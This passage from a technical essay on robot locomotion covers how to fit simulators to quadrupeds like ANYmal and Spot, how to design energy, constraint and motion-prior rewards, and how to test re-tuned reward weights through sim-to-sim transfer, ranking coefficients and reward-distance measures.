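In the first step of PACE, the engineer suspends the robot so that its legs hang free, then commands all the joints to swing back and forth at a rising frequency while logging their positions. About 20 seconds of data was enough for ANYmal. The legs must not touch anything, because a leg on the ground also has to move the body. The body's inertia at the joint is 10 to 100 times that of the leg and motor, and would hide their properties.

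The software then replays the same commands in 4,096 copies of the simulated robot, each with a different guess at the simulator parameters. For every joint it guesses the inertia, damping, friction and bias (a constant offset in the joint's position). It also guesses a single delay for the whole robot, so a robot with twelve joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 unknowns. The error of a guess is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|q_i^{\text{real}}-q_i^{\text{sim}}\big\|^2,$$

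the squared difference between real and simulated joint positions, averaged over $k$ moments. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the guess with the smallest error, which takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

PACE doesn't fit the joint controllers' gains, so the engineer has to know them already. Doubling a joint's inertia, its damping and both controller gains would, friction aside, leave its motion unchanged, so the engineer couldn't distinguish the two versions from recorded positions. The speed-against-effort example had a similar ambiguity, because only the product of weight and damping could be determined from the robot's speed.

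A fitted value may also compensate for an error elsewhere in the model. On Tytan, one of the group's own quadrupeds, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was about four times the motor's expected value. The researchers then timed a leg segment as it swung freely and found that the thigh's inertia was 0.079 kg m², while the design files gave 0.023. The fit had apparently added part of the missing thigh inertia to the joint. This does no harm while both values stay the same, but an engineer who later corrects the thigh's inertia would have to fit the joints again.

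After switching physics engines, an engineer could replay the old recording in the new engine and repeat the fit overnight, without using the robot. However, a recording made with the robot in the air contains no information about ground contact, so it wouldn't reveal differences such as how MuJoCo and PhysX report contact forces. Bjelonic and colleagues list fitting contact parameters as future work.

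### An energy penalty in watts

With the joints fitted, Bjelonic and colleagues train policies on only four reward terms:

$$r=c_v r_v+c_c r_c+\kappa\,(c_e r_e+c_f r_f).$$

Here $r_v$ rewards the commanded speed and turning rate, $r_c$ flags collisions and joints at their limits, $r_e$ is energy use, and $r_f$ is how fast each foot is moving when it lands. The factor $\kappa$ rises from 0 towards 1 during training and typically reaches one half after 500 updates. The robot can therefore find a gait early on, while the penalties are small, and then refine it as they approach full strength.

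The energy term comes from motor physics:

$$r_e=\frac{1}{\|\hat v\|^2+1}\Big[\sum_j \frac{R_j}{n_j^2k_j^2}\,\tau_j^2+P_{\text{mech}}+\sum_b m_b\,g\,v_{b,z}\Big].$$

The first sum is the heat in the motor coils, where $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, $R_j$ the coil's resistance, $n_j$ the gear ratio and $k_j$ the motor constant (torque per ampere). $P_{\text{mech}}$ is the mechanical power, torque times joint speed. It is negative when the legs drive the motors, and the formula then counts only the fraction that the robot can recover, which is 30% for Tytan and nothing for ANYmal. The last sum is the power needed to raise each body part, with mass $m_b$ and upward speed $v_{b,z}$. Dividing by the squared commanded speed $\|\hat v\|^2$ plus 1 keeps the penalties for fast commands from being much larger than those for slow ones.

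For Tytan's hip motors, $R$ is 1.04 ohms, $n$ is 5.6 and $k$ is 0.59, so the coils give off about 0.095 watts of heat per squared newton-metre. A torque of 20 newton-metres produces 38 watts, and 40 newton-metres produces 152. The motors of Minimal, a 4.2-kilogram robot, give off between 1.2 and 5.9 watts per squared newton-metre, depending on the joint's position, which changes the gear ratio. An engineer who replaces a motor can look up the new constants.

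The energy term itself still needs a weight, though:

| | Tytan | ANYmal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (kg) | 52.3 | 52.8 | 4.2 |
| Velocity tracking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Energy | −0.00016 | −0.00016 | −0.00128 |
| Collisions | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Foot speed at landing | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Three of the four weights are the same on all three robots, but the energy weight is eight times larger on Minimal. Some increase makes sense, because a light robot uses less power and the energy penalty would otherwise have little effect on its training. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, 200 watts on ANYmal and 25 watts on Minimal both subtract 0.016 from the reward. But Bjelonic and colleagues give no rule for the factor of eight, and scaling by mass would have given about 12.5.

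The landing penalty is meant to limit gear wear and noise, which the simulator doesn't compute. Even this short reward therefore includes a term that substitutes for missing physics.

### One reward, three models of ANYmal

Bjelonic and colleagues also trained three ANYmal policies with identical rewards, changing only how the simulator modelled the joints. One policy was trained with the robot's design file alone, one with a neural network trained to imitate ANYmal's motors, and one with the PACE fit. None was trained with randomised dynamics.

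The real robot was commanded to walk forwards at 1 metre per second. With the first policy, it lost control within about three seconds and a crane had to catch it. With the other two, it walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. A better joint model therefore let the robot walk without any change to the reward. PACE also needed less data than the motor network. The original 2019 version of that network used about four minutes of data from torque sensors, which many robots lack.

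The design-file model might still have worked with different training. The researchers left out domain randomisation, which might have helped, and they didn't try other rewards. A more cautious reward might have kept the robot upright, though its gait might have been slower or less efficient.

Bjelonic and colleagues also measured endurance on a 400-metre running track. The cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled, so lower is better. ANYmal's was 1.27, 32% lower than the 1.86 in an earlier study. It covered 4.1 kilometres on one battery charge instead of 2.6. They attribute the improvement to straighter knees, which the policy could adopt because it didn't have to tolerate randomised dynamics.

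But the new tests used an ANYmal D at 10 °C and the old ones an ANYmal C at 26 °C, and the training methods also differed, so the 32% can't be credited to the energy formula alone. The researchers also report that the energy spent on walking itself roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.53. They appear to have assumed that both robots' electronics used the same energy per metre, although ANYmal C walked more slowly and so its electronics ran for longer over each metre. If both robots' electronics drew the same power, the ANYmal C figure would be nearer 1.0.

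In faster runs, ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 in reality, because the battery couldn't deliver more current. Bjelonic and colleagues plan to add the electrical limits to the simulator, which would avoid the need for another hardware-specific reward penalty to discourage high currents.

### Fitting the simulator to a walking robot

Recordings of a robot walking contain ground contact, but they are hard to compare with a simulation. A tiny difference in one step changes the next, so after a few seconds the real and simulated robots are moving differently, even if the simulator is nearly right.

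One solution is to ignore the timing. The software collects all the angles a knee passed through on the real robot and in simulation, sorts the two lists and compares them entry by entry. If the real angles were 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated ones were 12, 20 and 34, the gaps are 2, 0 and 4, and the average is 2 degrees. This average is the Wasserstein distance for a single quantity.

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, used this kind of measure and a second one to choose simulator parameters for Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot. They trained a policy with default parameters, ran it on the robot through four sequences of commands, and compared the joint positions, joint speeds and policy commands with those in simulation. An evolutionary search then adjusted eight parameters, two for joint friction and six for the torque available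 at different motor speeds. The fitted friction was 0.18 newton-metres in the knees but only 0.008 in the hips. This is consistent with Spot's design, in which only the knees have a screw drive.

A policy retrained with these parameters ran at 5.2 metres per second on the real robot, up from 3.8. Spot's standard controller reaches 1.6. But the researchers also changed the reward. They describe "only minor weight value adjustments" to maintain the quality of the motion, but don't say which of the sixteen reward terms they changed or by how much. Their general procedure also lists reward adjustment as a possible step after a simulator update. So a measured, successful correction of the simulator reduced re-tuning but didn't eliminate it, and some of the extra speed may have come from the new weights.

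Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, kept the reward and continued training the old policy in a corrected simulator. To correct the simulator, they recorded 64 four-second walks on a Unitree Go2, a little over four minutes in all, without cameras to track the robot's position. They then trained a small neural network to add a correcting torque to each simulated joint, rather than fitting only fixed parameters. An evolutionary search adjusted the network until the simulated joint positions, joint speeds and commands had nearly the same distributions as the real ones.

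To test the method, they tied a spring to one of the robot's hind legs. When commanded to walk forwards at 1 metre per second for four seconds, the original policy stopped 2 metres short. After fine-tuning, it stopped 0.18 metres short. It could also walk sideways in a direction where it had previously failed. In another test, the robot walked on its hind legs, and fine-tuning cut its forward drift while stepping sideways from 1.2 metres to 0.2 metres. Performance on one turning command got slightly worse.

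The engineer still has to choose what kind of correction to fit. Dao and Fern compared the options in trials with a second simulator in place of the robot. When the only errors were in friction and inertia, adjusting those values worked very well, and the neural networks at best made no difference. With a simulated spring, the neural networks worked better, and policies fine-tuned after adjusting only friction and inertia did much worse than the original policy.

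The method also needs a policy that already works reasonably well. Dao and Fern tried it on Digit, a humanoid that kept falling when told to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward walking, and fitting to them produced no corrections that reproduced the fall. Fine-tuned policies failed the same way. Adding recordings of falls doesn't solve this, because robots fall in many ways, and a simulator can match them by making the robot fall for the wrong reason.

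A good fit to one gait is also weak evidence of a good fit to others. If an engineer later changes the reward and the robot adopts a new gait, it may reach joint positions and speeds that were absent from the correcting network's training recordings. A policy could then exploit the network's errors, as Sims's swimmers exploited his simulator's time steps.

### Measuring the cost on the robot

Some quantities that rewards penalize are hard to simulate. The power that a robot draws from its battery, for example, depends on its motors, their control electronics and other subsystems, and engineers usually approximate it with a formula. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) instead recorded the battery current of a walking Unitree Go1 and trained a neural network to predict it from joint torques and speeds. They then used the negative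 of the predicted current as a reward term in simulation.

The researchers expected policies to exploit this network's errors, so they penalised each new policy for differing greatly from the policy it started from. They then tested the six best candidates on the robot, added the new recordings to the data and retrained the network. Four such rounds used 384,000 measurements, a little over two hours of walking.

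For comparison, they fine-tuned the same original policy with a standard formula for mechanical power and coil heating, and tested the same number of policies on the robot. The table gives the reduction in power compared with the original policy, excluding the power the robot uses when its motors are idle.

| Walking speed | Standard formula | Learned power model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% | 28.4% |
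| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% | 24.2% |

Using the learned model cut total power, including idle power, by about 20% at all three speeds. The standard formula's predictions generally correlated negatively with the measured savings, and many policies that it predicted would use less power used more.

This result casts doubt on PACE's energy term, which also consists mainly of mechanical power and coil heating. But a power formula can only be as accurate as the torques and speeds that go into it, and PACE first fits the simulated joints, including their damping, to the real ones. Nai and colleagues don't describe such a fit. They also tested the formula on policies optimised against it, which are the most likely to exploit its errors. Neither study compares a fitted simulator with a learned power model on the same robot.

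A reward term called "battery current" makes clear what the engineer wants to reduce, even if its predictions are imperfect, and anyone with the robot can check them against measurements. The learned model is specific to one robot, so an engineer would have to collect new data for different motors. But it should remain usable after a change of simulator, as long as the new simulator's torques and speeds are realistic.

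The weight on the power term still needs tuning. Nai and colleagues found that the best value changed whenever they retrained the power model, so in each round they tried three weights along with three limits on how much the policy could change. They also tested only one robot, on flat ground.

### Limits instead of penalties

Many penalties exist only to keep a quantity within an acceptable range. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, state such ranges directly. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect every limit:

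$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $J_{C_k}$ is the expected discounted total of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is its limit. Like ROGER's limits, these have physical meanings, but Kim and colleagues enforce them with a different algorithm and use many more of them.

Some of the constraints limit how often something may happen, such as a joint exceeding its rated torque or the body touching the ground. Others limit an average, such as a foot's sliding speed while on the ground. The software can read the limits on joint angle, speed and torque from the robot's description file. With these constraints, only three reward terms remain, which cover command tracking, squared torque and smooth commands.

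To enforce the limits, the algorithm adds $\log(d_k-J_{C_k})/t$ to the objective for each constraint, where $t$ controls how sharply the term acts. The logarithm falls steeply as the policy approaches a limit, which pushes the policy back. An untrained policy usually violates several limits, which would make the logarithm undefined, so the algorithm temporarily raises each violated limit to just above the policy's current cost and lowers it as the policy improves.

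The speed-against-effort example shows how a limit differs from a penalty. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for matching a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, and its motors may deliver at most 1 unit of power. With a damping of 1, power is $v^2$, so the robot can walk at 1 metre per second. If the engineer doubles the damping, power becomes $2v^2$, and the robot can walk at only $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ metres per second. To restore the old speed, the engineer would have to raise the limit to 2, and so would see that the motors now need twice the power. In the original example, the engineer halved a weight instead, which hid this change.

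Limits of this kind also need less re-tuning when the control step changes. "Joints may exceed their torque limit in 1% of steps" means much the same at 50 steps a second as at 100. But the smoothness term in Kim and colleagues' reward uses squared differences between successive joint targets, so its weight would still need correcting.

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six quadrupeds and one two-legged robot to cross difficult terrain, with tests in simulation and on real robots. They changed only the reward weight on torque between robots. They started with the weight that worked for their reference robot, Raibo, and scaled it inversely with mass, so a robot with half the mass would get twice the reward weight. They then adjusted it by hand after watching the robot move.

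Some limits come from a specification sheet, but someone has to choose the permitted body height, the timing of the footsteps and how high the feet should rise. Bjelonic and colleagues object that constraints shift part of the tuning to these choices. The criticism is fair, but "lift the feet at least 10 centimetres" is easier to discuss and check than a reward weight of 0.5. Like ROGER, constraints also depend on correct measurements.

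### Copying a dog

Other penalties exist only to make the robot move naturally. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced 13 hand-written style terms with only 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They converted the recordings to the proportions of a Unitree A1.

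During training, a second neural network, the discriminator, sees short movements from the dog and from the simulated robot and learns to tell them apart. It aims to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. The robot's style reward is

$$r^s=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's output. A movement that passes for the dog's earns 1, an uncertain case with $D=0$ earns 0.75, and an obvious robot movement earns 0. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a reward for following speed commands.

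Without any style reward, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, much like the invented exploit in the previous section. The researchers considered this too violent to try on a real robot. With the style reward, the robot followed its commands, changed gait as its speed rose, and had a lower cost of transport in simulation than a robot trained on the 13 terms. The policy also worked on the physical A1.

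This reward may survive a simulator change better than a list of torque penalties, because both of its parts depend on how the robot moves, not on the torques it uses. In Fu and colleagues' small test problems, rewards that depended only on the state still worked after the dynamics changed, while those that also depended on actions did not. But their rewards stayed fixed after the change, whereas the discriminator learns from scratch in each training run. Escontrela and colleagues didn't test a second physics engine.

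Engineers still have to choose the weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and may need to adjust them if new simulator physics makes the dog's gait harder to reproduce. The reward also has no torque term, so it protects the motors only to the extent that moving like a dog happens to put little strain on them. Kim and colleagues also object that the available recordings limit which motions a policy can learn. An engineer who wants a gait that no one has recorded would need new data or hand-written reward terms.

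### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Some reward terms are there only to help the robot learn. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding such a term does not change which policies are best, whatever the dynamics, if the term is potential-based. A potential-based term, like the one used to remedy the circling bicycle, adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$.

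The proof compares the values of actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return the robot can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the extra term, this becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The amount subtracted is the same for every action available in that state, so the best action stays the same. This result holds in any simulator because the argument doesn't depend on how the robot gets from one state to the next.

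Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping term doesn't have this form, there are dynamics and a base reward for which it makes the wrong policy optimal. An ordinary bonus for good posture may therefore be harmless in one simulator and harmful in another, even if its weight stays the same.

The guarantee covers only the added shaping term. Shaping doesn't stop the best policy for the base reward from changing with the simulator. In the speed-against-effort example, doubling the damping lowers the best speed with or without shaping. Shaping also can't add a preference between behaviors. If the base reward scores an upright and a stooped walk equally, a potential-based posture term leaves them tied, because whatever the robot gains by straightening up is offset elsewhere in the return. A penalty that protects a gearbox must therefore stay in the base reward.

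Walking robots' episodes often end in a fall. The designer has to set the potential to zero at that point, or the leftover value can favour some ways of ending over others. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may never find.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon et al., 2023) compares potential-based reward terms with ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to their weights and so easier to tune. Using them may therefore leave engineers with fewer weights to revisit after a simulator change, although Jeon and colleagues varied the scale of the terms, not the physics engine.

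## Testing a re-tuned reward

Engineers may adjust the reward even with a fitted simulator, as Miller and colleagues did for Spot. They can test the changed reward in four ways, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

### Keep the measures of success fixed

The engineer should choose evaluation metrics before changing the reward weights and keep those metrics fixed, because returns under two different rewards aren't comparable. In the invented example with the sliding exploit, the weight that favoured the exploit produced the highest return.

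*UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots in two physics engines, has this problem because its reward weights often differ between the engines. For a Unitree G1 humanoid walking on flat ground, the policy trained in MotrixSim had an average return of 408, and the one trained in MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo, had 354. That gap doesn't show which policy walks better. The researchers therefore ran each policy in both engines and scored it both times with the weights it was trained with. The MotrixSim policy's return was 405 in MuJoCoUni, so changing engines hardly affected it.

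A single metric can miss a decline in performance. UniLab counts an episode as a success if it doesn't end early. In a task where the humanoid copies a recorded flip off a wall, both policies succeeded every time in both engines. But when the policies switched engines, their average joint position error rose from 4.5 to 6.0 centimetres in one direction and from 4.3 to 6.2 in the other. The metrics should also cover whatever the changed term was meant to control, so an engineer who lowers a torque penalty should track peak torque and motor power.

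The engineer also needs several training runs for each reward. When *PhySA* moved its smoothness reward to the Unitree G1 in a different engine, joint acceleration rose by 3.4%. After the researchers calibrated the survival bonus and searched for better training settings, joint acceleration fell by 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant over three runs, so these results don't show that the re-tuning worked.

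Someone still has to watch the robot, because policies can game metrics too. They should preferably watch from several angles, since video often misled the vision model in the BIRD study.

### Log every term separately

The total reward can look normal while one of its terms has stopped working. A collision penalty that is always zero may mean that the robot has learned not to hit anything, or that the engine no longer reports contacts, as with Ant after the MuJoCo upgrade. The engineer can find out which by deliberately causing a collision, such as by dropping the simulated robot on its side. If the penalty is still zero, the measurement is broken.

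Other terms saturate, staying so close to their highest or lowest value that they no longer distinguish better behaviour from worse. With Rudin and colleagues' speed term and a command of 2 metres per second, standing still earns 0.0000001 and walking at 0.5 metres per second earns 0.0001, so a robot that has just started to move gets almost no reward for it. The impact penalty on Disney's Olaf saturates at its cap, beyond which harder impacts add no further penalty.

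Logged values also reveal differences that don't show up in the weights. Rudin and colleagues' speed term and UniLab's both use the number 0.25, but the first divides the squared error by 0.25 and the second divides it by 0.25 squared. An error of 0.5 metres per second therefore earns 0.37 under Rudin and colleagues' formula and 0.02 under UniLab's.

The logged terms should add up to the total reward, unless the code raises negative totals to zero. A mismatch can expose mislabelled entries like those in Ant's old logs. But a log can't reveal a missing term, such as one for the direction a humanoid faces.

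### Remove the added terms and retrain

To learn what an added reward term compensates for, the engineer can remove it, retrain, and see which metrics get worse. If a weight was changed instead, the engineer can restore the old value and retrain. Running the test in both the old and new simulators gives more information than running it in one.

| Where removing the term causes harm | Likely explanation |
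|---|---|
| Both simulators | the term expresses part of the task, or the algorithm needs it to learn |
| Only the new simulator | it compensates for something in the new physics or its settings |
| Only the physical robot | it stands in for physics that both simulators lack |
| Nowhere | it is redundant, or another term does the same job |

If removing the term causes harm in both simulators, the engineer can take a policy that already walks well and fine-tune it without the term. If the gait stays good, the algorithm probably needed the term only to find that gait.

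Testing five added terms is practical when each run takes 20 minutes. The full reward and five versions that each omit one term, with three runs each in two simulators, require 36 runs, or 12 hours on one graphics card. If two terms both suppress shaking, though, removing either one alone would have no visible effect, and the engineer might wrongly delete both. Testing every combination of the five terms would catch this, but it would take 32 rewards instead of six.

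If a simulator doesn't model gear wear, tests in it can't show that a knee penalty is unnecessary. The engineer should therefore compare the measured knee torques with the gear's limits before trying the new policy on the robot.

### Run the policy in a second physics engine

A policy that exploits an error in one physics engine will often fail in another, so running it in a second engine can reveal the exploit. Robotics researchers call this test sim-to-sim transfer. It needs no retraining and puts no hardware at risk.

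*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou et al., 2025) trained humanoid policies to copy 14 recorded motions and tested them in four simulators. An attempt failed if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the success rates of policies trained in a single simulator.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
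| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet policies transferred poorly between them. PolySim matches settings such as friction, motor gains and time step as closely as the simulators allow, so one careless setting is unlikely to explain these failures. Training in all three simulators at once raised the success rate in MuJoCo to about 56%.

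Success in one new simulator is not enough, because the policy may still fail in another. In a test with a single motion, a policy trained in Isaac Gym with domain randomisation always succeeded in Genesis but only 10% of the time in MuJoCo.

Other groups report much better transfer from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. A humanoid policy in *GLoRI* (2026) completed 97% of the motions it had trained on and 94% of new ones. In *MASkillBlender* (2026), where two humanoids cooperate, the policies for one task succeeded in 99% of episodes. For a second task, carrying a box together, the researchers trained the policy further with broader domain randomisation before testing it, so the result doesn't show how well the original policy transferred. UniLab's policies succeeded in at least 91% of episodes after switching engines. These studies differ in their tasks, their randomisation and how strictly they define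 success, so there is no standard pass mark.

A failure doesn't prove that the reward is at fault either. *SKooP*'s robot failed in MuJoCo until the researchers corrected the rotor inertia.

Engines can also share errors. An engineer usually builds both simulated robots from the same design file, so a wrong thigh inertia like Tytan's would be wrong in both. Both simulations may also assume ideal motors. A humanoid that hops backwards would pass in any accurate engine.

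The choice of second engine therefore matters. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) uses MuJoCo for this test, citing an earlier finding that its dynamics are closer to the real robot's than Isaac Gym's. *Too Much of a Good Thing* also validates its MuJoCo model against the hardware, so a pass there is stronger evidence. The deployment tools in *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) use the same observation and control code in the simulated check as on the robot, so the check can catch software mistakes, such as joints in the wrong order, even if the physics is no more realistic.

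### Compare the reward's ranking with a person's

All four tests require a trained policy, and so they examine only the behaviour that training happened to find. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that can test a reward before training. A person ranks a set of recorded behaviours, and the reward ranks the same recordings by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

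$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means the rankings are reversed.

In the paper's example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward ranks that driver above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car but agree with the rest of the ranking. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx 0.67$.

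The invented walking robot shows what the coefficient can and can't detect. Suppose a person prefers walking to standing still, and standing still to the exploit. In the new simulator, the scores are:

| Effort weight | The reward's ranking, best first | Coefficient, all three behaviours | Coefficient, exploit not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | standing, walking, exploit | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.05 | walking, exploit, standing | 0.33 | 1 |
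| 0.02 | exploit, walking, standing | −0.33 | 1 |

The coefficient shows the mistake at 0.02 only if the recordings include the exploit. Because every pair counts equally, the coefficient is also the same at 0.1 and 0.05, although the robot walks only at 0.05. An engineer should therefore also check which behaviour gets the highest reward.

The recordings must come from the new simulator. In the old one, walking earned more reward than standing still at a weight of 0.1, so a reward with that weight would get a perfect score on old recordings of those two behaviours, even though it now makes the robot stand still.

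Muslimani and colleagues recommend recording very different behaviours, for instance by running policies partly trained on different rewards. They tested the coefficient on the hungry-and-thirsty grid task that Booth and colleagues used, where scores from 12 recordings closely tracked scores from 1,200. A walking robot can misbehave in many more ways, so it may need more recordings.

In their user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for this task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the rewards, the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so the study didn't test whether people rank behaviours reliably.

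A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), describes a task closer to re-tuning. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see the returns for both clips in a pair, but only six saw the coefficient.

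The researchers trained policies on each participant's final reward and measured how often the lander touched down on the pad. The success rate averaged 63% for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and results varied widely within them. Policies trained on the task's default reward succeeded 100% of the time, so a better ranking score didn't guarantee a good reward. Tuning was also still laborious, as participants made an average of 44 changes with the coefficient and 50 without it.

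The 2026 paper therefore also lets software choose the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient called Soft-TAC:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big)\big].$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two clips, $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to a difference. Because $\tanh$ levels off, one mistaken judgement has limited influence. Rewards learned this way led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard method, but the difference wasn't significant.

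### Measure the distance between two rewards

Other measures compare an old reward with a new one directly, without human rankings or trained policies. Gleave and colleagues introduced one called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first transforms each reward $R$ to remove any potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

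The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If $R$ consists only of a potential-based term, everything on the right cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over many transitions, and converts it to a distance, which *STARC* (2023) gives as

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Rewards that differ only in shaping or overall scale have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, learned rewards close to the true reward produced good policies, even in a maze not used to learn them.

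EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it can evaluate a reward on transitions that no robot could make. UniLab's reward for a Unitree Go1 on rough ground weights speed tracking at 3 and squared joint acceleration at −0.00000025. If all twelve joints reversed from −10 to 10 radians per second in a single 0.02-second step, the acceleration penalty would be 3, equal to the reward for perfect speed tracking. Such jumps don't happen in normal walking, but they could strongly influence EPIC's distance.

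Wulfe and colleagues proposed an alternative, DARD, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). It uses a model of the environment to draw states that could plausibly follow:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ one that could follow $s'$. The last term can still involve an impossible jump, from $S'$ to $S''$, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out, though the two states are usually close together.

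EPIC can be misleading when only the simulator has changed. In the speed-against-effort example, the reward depends on the robot's speed and the motor's force, but not directly on damping. When the engineer doubles the damping, the reward formula stays the same, so the EPIC distance between the rewards before and after the change is 0, even though the best speed falls. When the engineer then halves the effort weight, the distance becomes positive, even though the best speed returns to its old value.

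DARD also gives a distance of 0 for an unchanged reward, because it compares both rewards under one model of the dynamics. But an engineer can compare the old and new weights twice, once with each simulator as the model. If the two distances differ, the change in weights matters more in one simulator than in the other.

The engineer could measure the effect of the simulator itself by running a fixed set of policies in both simulators, scoring them with the same weights, and comparing the two rankings using the coefficient's formula. If the engineer suspects a measurement error, it is simpler to compare the reward code's outputs for identical states, as anyboby did for Ant and Humanoid.

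### Keep a record of the change

Test results are more useful later if the engineer writes down what changed and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It records why the designers chose a system's rewards and other components, which performance metrics they considered, and when they should update the report. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) calls it a living document because designers revise it as the system and their assumptions change.

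Their main concern is systems that affect the public, such as video recommendations, and they want regulators to be able to read the reports. A robotics group could start with just a log of changes. An entry for the speed-against-effort example, with a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Simulator change | doubled joint damping from 1 to 2 to match measurements on the robot |
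| Reward change | halved the effort weight from 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Reason | speed had fallen from 0.91 to 0.83 metres per second |
| Side effect | motor power is now 1.65 units, up from 0.83 |
| Condition for removal | restore 0.1 if damping returns to 1, or if the motors overheat |

A colleague who read about the side effect would know that the new weight gives the motors less protection. The condition for removal would keep the weight from staying in the reward after the simulator setting it compensates for is gone.

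The published examples of Reward Reports cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, but no walking robot. Robotics groups may keep similar records privately. They usually publish a list of final weights, sometimes with the purpose of each term, as in SayTap and Menlo's guide, but rarely a history of changes.

UniLab's reward lists are hard to interpret without that history. Its rewards for the Go1 and Go2 quadrupeds on rough ground have the same weights in both engines. But for the G1 humanoid on flat ground, the penalty on body height has a weight of −500 in MuJoCoUni and −120 in MotrixSim, and the MotrixSim reward has five extra terms, mostly to shape the gait. The two versions also differ in their speed commands, in how far each policy output moves the joints, and in how far the robot may tilt before an episode ends. The extra terms might compensate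 for MotrixSim's physics or for one of these other settings, or they might no longer be needed.
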